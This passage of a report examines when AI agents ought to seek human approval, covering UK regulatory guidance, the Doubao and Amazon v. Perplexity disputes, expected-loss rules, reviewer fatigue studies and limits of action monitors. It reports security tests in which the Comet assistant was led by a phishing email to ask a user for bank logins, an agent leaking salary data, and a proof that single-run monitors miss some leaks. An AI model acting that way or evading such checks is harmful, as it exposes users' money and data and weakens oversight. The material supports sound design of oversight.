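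In Britain, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval but does not set any. It also warns readers not to treat it as current or future policy. It mentions software that restricts an agent's actions or access to data only as a feature some systems may have.

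The DRCF also wants human involvement in significant decisions to be "not tokenistic but genuinely capable of oversight and intervention". The regulators recognise that agents make this harder, because an agent might compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at once, leaving the user little chance to follow. Companies that responded to the DRCF's call for views pointed out that monitoring every step is hard in practice when several agents work together, and suggested overseeing outputs and outcomes instead. That could work for a weekly sales report, but a review of the £4,800 payment's outcome would come after the money had gone.

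The paper describes binding law but has no legal force itself. All four regulators agree that existing UK rules apply to agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it.

### Consent from the user and the platform

The owners of platforms where agents act also want some control over what agents do. If a manager lets an agent use the company's account on a shopping site, the site's owner may still object.

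#### The Doubao phone

In December 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a test phone with an assistant called Doubao. The assistant had a system permission that let it read the screen and simulate the user's taps in any app, so one grant covered both data access and action.

Within days, users of the Doubao assistant were logged out of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and two large banks' apps told them to turn the assistant off before continuing. In *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, Lv, Li and Zheng report that WeChat denied taking any specific action and suggested that existing security checks might have reacted. They also report the Doubao team's reply that the assistant needed the user's authorisation to operate the phone, and that it would not make payments or verify the user's identity on their behalf.

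On the day the phone launched, a Chinese standards committee for cloud computing published guidelines on how agents should interact with apps. The guidelines, which come from an industry body and are not law, prohibit an agent from bypassing an app's verification by imitating the user. Lv and colleagues noted at the time that a working system of dual authorisation, with consent from both the user and the app, would take longer.

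WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since offered phone makers such a system. Cheng, in *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms*, describes how it works:

1. The user asks the phone's assistant to message or call someone.
2. The assistant works out what the user wants and sends WeChat an instruction through an encrypted channel.
3. WeChat's own agent carries out the instruction and reports the result.

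The phone's assistant no longer needs to read the screen, so it can send a message without seeing the user's other chats. This separates action from data access better than the Doubao phone did. The assistant should also make fewer mistakes, because one that imitates taps can choose the wrong person when WeChat changes its layout. But the channel covers only calls and messages to specified contacts, and Tencent decides which phone makers can use it. The app's authorisation also doesn't check whether each message should go to its recipient.

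#### Amazon v. Perplexity

The same dispute reached the US courts in a case about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had repeatedly refused to make the assistant identify itself. Amazon also cited security tests in which Comet opened a phishing email, visited the malicious site and asked the user for their bank login. It sued Perplexity in November.

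Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. The judge accepted that Perplexity had the user's permission but found strong evidence that it lacked Amazon's.

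The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity, which returns instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

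The court also worried that if Perplexity were committing a crime by entering Amazon's systems, as Amazon's argument implied, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court refused and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

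The August decision concerns only a preliminary order and the facts before the court, and does not give users a general right to send agents wherever they like. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds or on different evidence. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has taken up that option. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The same weekend it began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A company that uses an assistant to shop on Amazon without Amazon's permission may therefore be putting its own account at risk.

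#### Security against competition

The platforms have a reasonable case on security. An assistant that can read any screen and press any button can expose a bank account and messages from people who never agreed to let it read them. Platforms also argue that a shop will struggle to investigate an order the customer denies making if it does not know an agent placed it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

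Amazon's evidence of danger was weak. Smith noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. According to Perplexity, the expert also could not fully reproduce the risks. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

The argument for users is that they already have the right to shop on the site and should be free to choose their tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court and welcomed the decision. It holds that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat "bullying", as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports, and argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising. The court agreed that an injunction would have reduced consumer choice.

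Platforms have a commercial reason to refuse rivals' agents. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had finished testing a prototype agent for WeChat, and Tencent's shares closed up 10.5% that day. A platform that gains by keeping a rival's agent out has a conflict of interest, so its refusal is weak evidence that the agent is unsafe. Its consent is also weak evidence that the agent is safe if it consented as part of a commercial deal.

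Much of the disagreement is about whether agents must identify themselves. An agent that does so is easier to hold accountable but also easier to block. In the Comet case, the assistant did not send an identifying signal, a short piece of text that a browser sends to a website, which Amazon could have used to block it. Perplexity therefore had a commercial reason to omit the signal, whatever its view of user choice.

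Open banking offers one way to settle this. Payment firms must identify themselves to the bank, and the bank must give authorised firms access even if they compete with it. None of the texts discussed here places an equivalent duty on shops or messaging apps. The DRCF notes that competition problems could arise if dominant firms restrict interoperability in anti-competitive ways. This gives a regulator some basis for asking whether a platform blocked an agent for security or to protect its own agent.

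## Which actions are worth a second authorisation?

An approval gate has a cost even when the action is fine. The manager spends time on the request, the supplier waits for the money, and the manager will sometimes refuse a payment that was correct. A simple rule weighs this cost against the losses the gate prevents. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where:

- p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong;
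- d is the share of wrong actions that the approver stops;
- L is the loss that nobody could recover if the wrong action went ahead;
- c is the cost of the check, including the approver's time, the delay and any good actions wrongly refused.

Suppose that 1% of the assistant's payments are wrong and the manager stops 60% of those. A check takes two minutes of the manager's time at £30 an hour, or £1. (All these figures are invented.)

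| Action | Average loss prevented | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| £4,800 payment | 0.01 × 0.6 × £4,800 = £28.80 | £1 |
| £12 purchase | 0.01 × 0.6 × £12 = about 7p | £1 |

On these figures, a check pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about £167.

Wrongly refusing a request can cost more than the time spent reading it. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on the screen. At the manager's wage, that time would cost 14p to 32p. The volunteers also refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests. If the manager refuses one good payment in ten and each refusal costs £10 to sort out, that adds about £1 to the average check.

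The harm from delay varies more. A supplier may not mind waiting a day for payment, but a cheap flight could sell out in an hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a related choice, in which an agent lacks a piece of information and can either keep searching or ask a person. The higher the fee for asking, the longer the agent should search first. In one example, it asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60. The office assistant could likewise find the purchase order before asking the manager. But more searching can't replace approval of a new bank account, because a fraudster may control what the assistant finds.

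### When requests multiply

The rule treats each check separately, but the same manager makes all of them. Suppose the company also requires approval for 100 purchases of £12. Those checks would cost £100 and prevent £7.20 of losses. If they also tired the manager enough to lower d for the £4,800 payment from 60% to 20%, the check on that payment would prevent £9.60 of losses instead of £28.80. Such a fall is plausible, since Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

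*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated an overloaded reviewer using 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. Software scored each action for risk and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes until the number of requests exceeded a set capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would have a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

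| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the software sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to reviewers was less safe at every capacity. Turan stresses that no people took part and that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages also depend on a deliberately difficult set of actions, so only the general pattern is likely to carry over to an office.

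Requiring approval less often helps only if the right actions still need it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who tired over a session of ten tasks. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval, 62% when none did, and 31% when only amounts and new payees did. Most of the successful attacks under this narrower policy came from actions it allowed without approval. The policies' ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the difference between 31% and 35% is not meaningful.

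### Why the amount is a poor guide

The £167 figure assumes every payment is equally likely to be wrong, so it would make a poor company rule. If the company has paid the same landlord £4,800 a month for years, the chance of error might be 0.01%, and a check would prevent 29p of losses on average. A £150 payment to an account that first appeared in an email this morning might have a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check would prevent £9 on average. The figure also can't be applied to actions such as sharing a private folder, which involve no sum of money.

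Four other criteria each change a term in the rule.

| Criterion | What it changes | Example that a spending limit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The loss left after any repair | Sending a price list to a competitor |
| Harm to others | The loss, once it includes other people's | Sharing an employee's medical note |
| New recipient | The chance that the action is wrong | A £150 payment to an unfamiliar account |
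| Change of permissions | The losses that later actions could cause | Adding an account to the trusted list |

A company that counts only its own losses will require too few checks on actions that could harm others. If an employee's medical note is leaked, for example, the harm to the employee may never appear in the company's accounts.

Reversibility is the hardest of the four to judge, because an undo button doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo the harm. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade tool calls from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, for effects such as sending content to outsiders. They count a change as exactly restorable (R1) only if it meets three conditions:

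1. The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
2. The user or agent can restore that state without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Their default policy requires approval for any tool graded R2 or higher, meaning that even the best repair leaves some difference from the original state. Of the 536 tools they graded, 172 (32%) fall in that range.

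Restoring even a complete backup can cause damage. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased edits that someone else had made since. The tools' grades are also debatable. When one author, with help from an AI, regraded 148 of the tools, only 75 grades matched the original list, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it.

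*Parallax* (2026) describes software that saves the affected data before every destructive action, but says this can't recall a sent email. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rolling back an agent's decisions was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. A company should therefore assume that it can't reverse an action until someone has tested the reversal.

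### Small actions that add up

Four hundred purchases of £12 also come to £4,800, though no single one would justify a check. A cumulative limit requires approval once the total passes a threshold. The default policy in *Approve What, Exactly?* requires fresh approval after five actions other than reads, or $200 of spending, within ten minutes, and no standing permission can override this limit. In the simulations, an agent that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded without the limit and never with it.

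A ten-minute limit stops a burst of spending, but an agent that stayed just below $200 in every ten minutes could still spend almost $28,800 in a day. The company would also need daily and monthly limits, and should add up payments across all its assistants. It should keep a separate total for each recipient too, so that four payments of £1,200 to one account trigger the same check as a single payment of £4,800.

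An undo window keeps an action reversible for a time after it is taken. Suppose the shops allow cancellations until the next morning, and the assistant has bought 40 items at £12 each. The manager could review them all in one list that evening. If the manager still caught 60% of the errors, the review would prevent £2.88 of losses on average (0.01 × 0.6 × £480). That would justify up to about six minutes of the manager's time, whereas 40 separate requests would cost £40.

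A cooling-off period delays the action, which suits irreversible payments. The company could wait a day before its first payment to any new account and notify both the manager and the supplier's known contact. This gives the real supplier time to object. The wait achieves nothing if the fraudster controls the inbox that receives the notice, or if nobody reads it.

### Combinations of permitted steps

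Spending is easy to add up and check against a limit, but there is no comparable total for information. In an example from *ChainCaps* (2026), an agent that may read salary data and may send messages sends the salary data to an outsider. An assistant with 20 sources and 10 kinds of action has 200 source-action pairs and 1,900 combinations of two sources with one action, which is more than anyone will review beforehand.

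Waghmare and Sufi's software uses a blunt rule instead. Once the agent has read any data, every call that could send data out needs approval, unless all its destinations are on an approved list. They applied this rule to records of earlier agent runs. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a policy that required approval for writes but not reads. Stopping the 11 extra attacks depended on treating a web fetch as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the other policy.

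Hossain and colleagues' software instead traces which data the agent used to build each file. When the software could block actions as well as report them, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Some combinations cannot be caught by any check of this kind. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them depends on information the assistant may not reveal.

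The paper proves that a monitor can't detect any violation of this type if it looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A well-behaved assistant could have made either offer, so a monitor that flagged one would sometimes flag good behaviour. To detect these violations, the company must compare how the assistant behaves in different situations or accept some false alarms. Nine language models approved almost all the actions when judging them one at a time, but detected the problem when shown both runs together. The proof covers only one of the paper's eight classes of failure. A monitor with a detailed enough record of a single run can detect the other seven, although for one of them it will also raise some false alarms.

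### Three published policies

By default, the scientific-workflow system in *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) lets agents read without approval so that they can diagnose failed runs quickly, but requires approval for every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives a more general rule based on confidence, reversibility and cost.

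| Policy | Runs without asking | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Thareja and colleagues | Reads, and edits in the user's workflow and data folders | Writes elsewhere in the home directory, and every workflow submission |
| *Approve What, Exactly?* | Actions that meet none of the conditions in the next column | New recipients, large amounts, destructive actions, and anything over the cumulative limit |
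| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Reversible actions within budget that the agent expects to succeed | Irreversible actions, spending over the limit, and low confidence |

The last two policies would stop the £4,800 payment. The textbook's policy would also stop every £12 purchase, because it counts all purchases as irreversible. *Approve What, Exactly?* would allow purchases from a familiar shop up to the cumulative limit, which fits the expected-loss rule better. The textbook's confidence test would add little protection against fraud, because an assistant that believes a false invoice may be very confident.

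None of these lists can name every action in advance, so the order of the checks matters. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend that software first refuse forbidden actions, then allow those known to be low-risk, and send everything else to a person. An action nobody anticipated would then go to the manager.

### How much delegation consumers want

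Surveys suggest that people are happier to let AI compare products than to let it pay, though most of these surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Visa surveyed 2,065 people in the US and found that 72% had tried an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to pay on their behalf (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). The share who trusted it rose to 61% when the question named Visa as the company managing the payments, a result that favours Visa. PayPal and the software company Commerce surveyed 1,000 Australian online shoppers and found that 63% were interested in AI shopping tools, but only 4% wanted AI help at the point of payment (Tarre, 2026, *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*).

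People are more willing to delegate purchases to an agent when there are limits. Chain Store Age reports an Accenture survey in which 32% would let an agent make the final choice within set limits if they then made the payment themselves, while 9% would let it complete purchases alone. The Paypers reports that 40% of UK respondents surveyed by the payments firm Checkout.com would let an agent make boring purchases of up to £200. InternetRetailing's *Trust gap slows UK take-up of AI shopping agents* cites other research by the same firm, in which 37% of Britons said they would never delegate purchases to AI.

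These answers describe what people expect to want. People may loosen the limits once an agent has saved them some time, as many users of coding agents have done.

### The pressure to remove gates

A company buys an assistant to save time, and each gate uses up some of the time saved. The manager also sees the delay much more often than the benefit. At a 1% error rate and 60% detection, only six checks in 1,000 stop a wrong payment, so the other 994 seem to have achieved nothing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some users turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

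Some of this pressure is reasonable, since a gate on £12 purchases should be removed. The company can also reduce delays from the gates it keeps by letting the assistant work on other invoices while one awaits approval. But Salerno and colleagues point out that a long run of approvals may only reflect habit, so it is a poor reason to remove a gate.

Thareja and colleagues argue that "autonomy must follow evidence". They have not yet let any class of action run unattended by default, and plan to use records of which repairs worked without human correction to decide when to do so. The expected-loss rule shows how much evidence a company would need. If a check again costs £1 and catches 60% of errors, it is worth making on a £4,800 payment unless fewer than about one such payment in 2,900 is wrong. By a standard rule of thumb, the company would need about 8,600 payments in a row without an error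 to be 95% confident that errors are that rare. At 20 such payments a month, this would take 36 years. For £200 purchases, 360 in a row without an error would be enough.

A company can therefore gather enough evidence within months to stop checking small, frequent purchases, but probably never enough to stop checking large payments. Even a long clean record is weak evidence about fraud, because a fraudster may not try until the second authorisation is removed.
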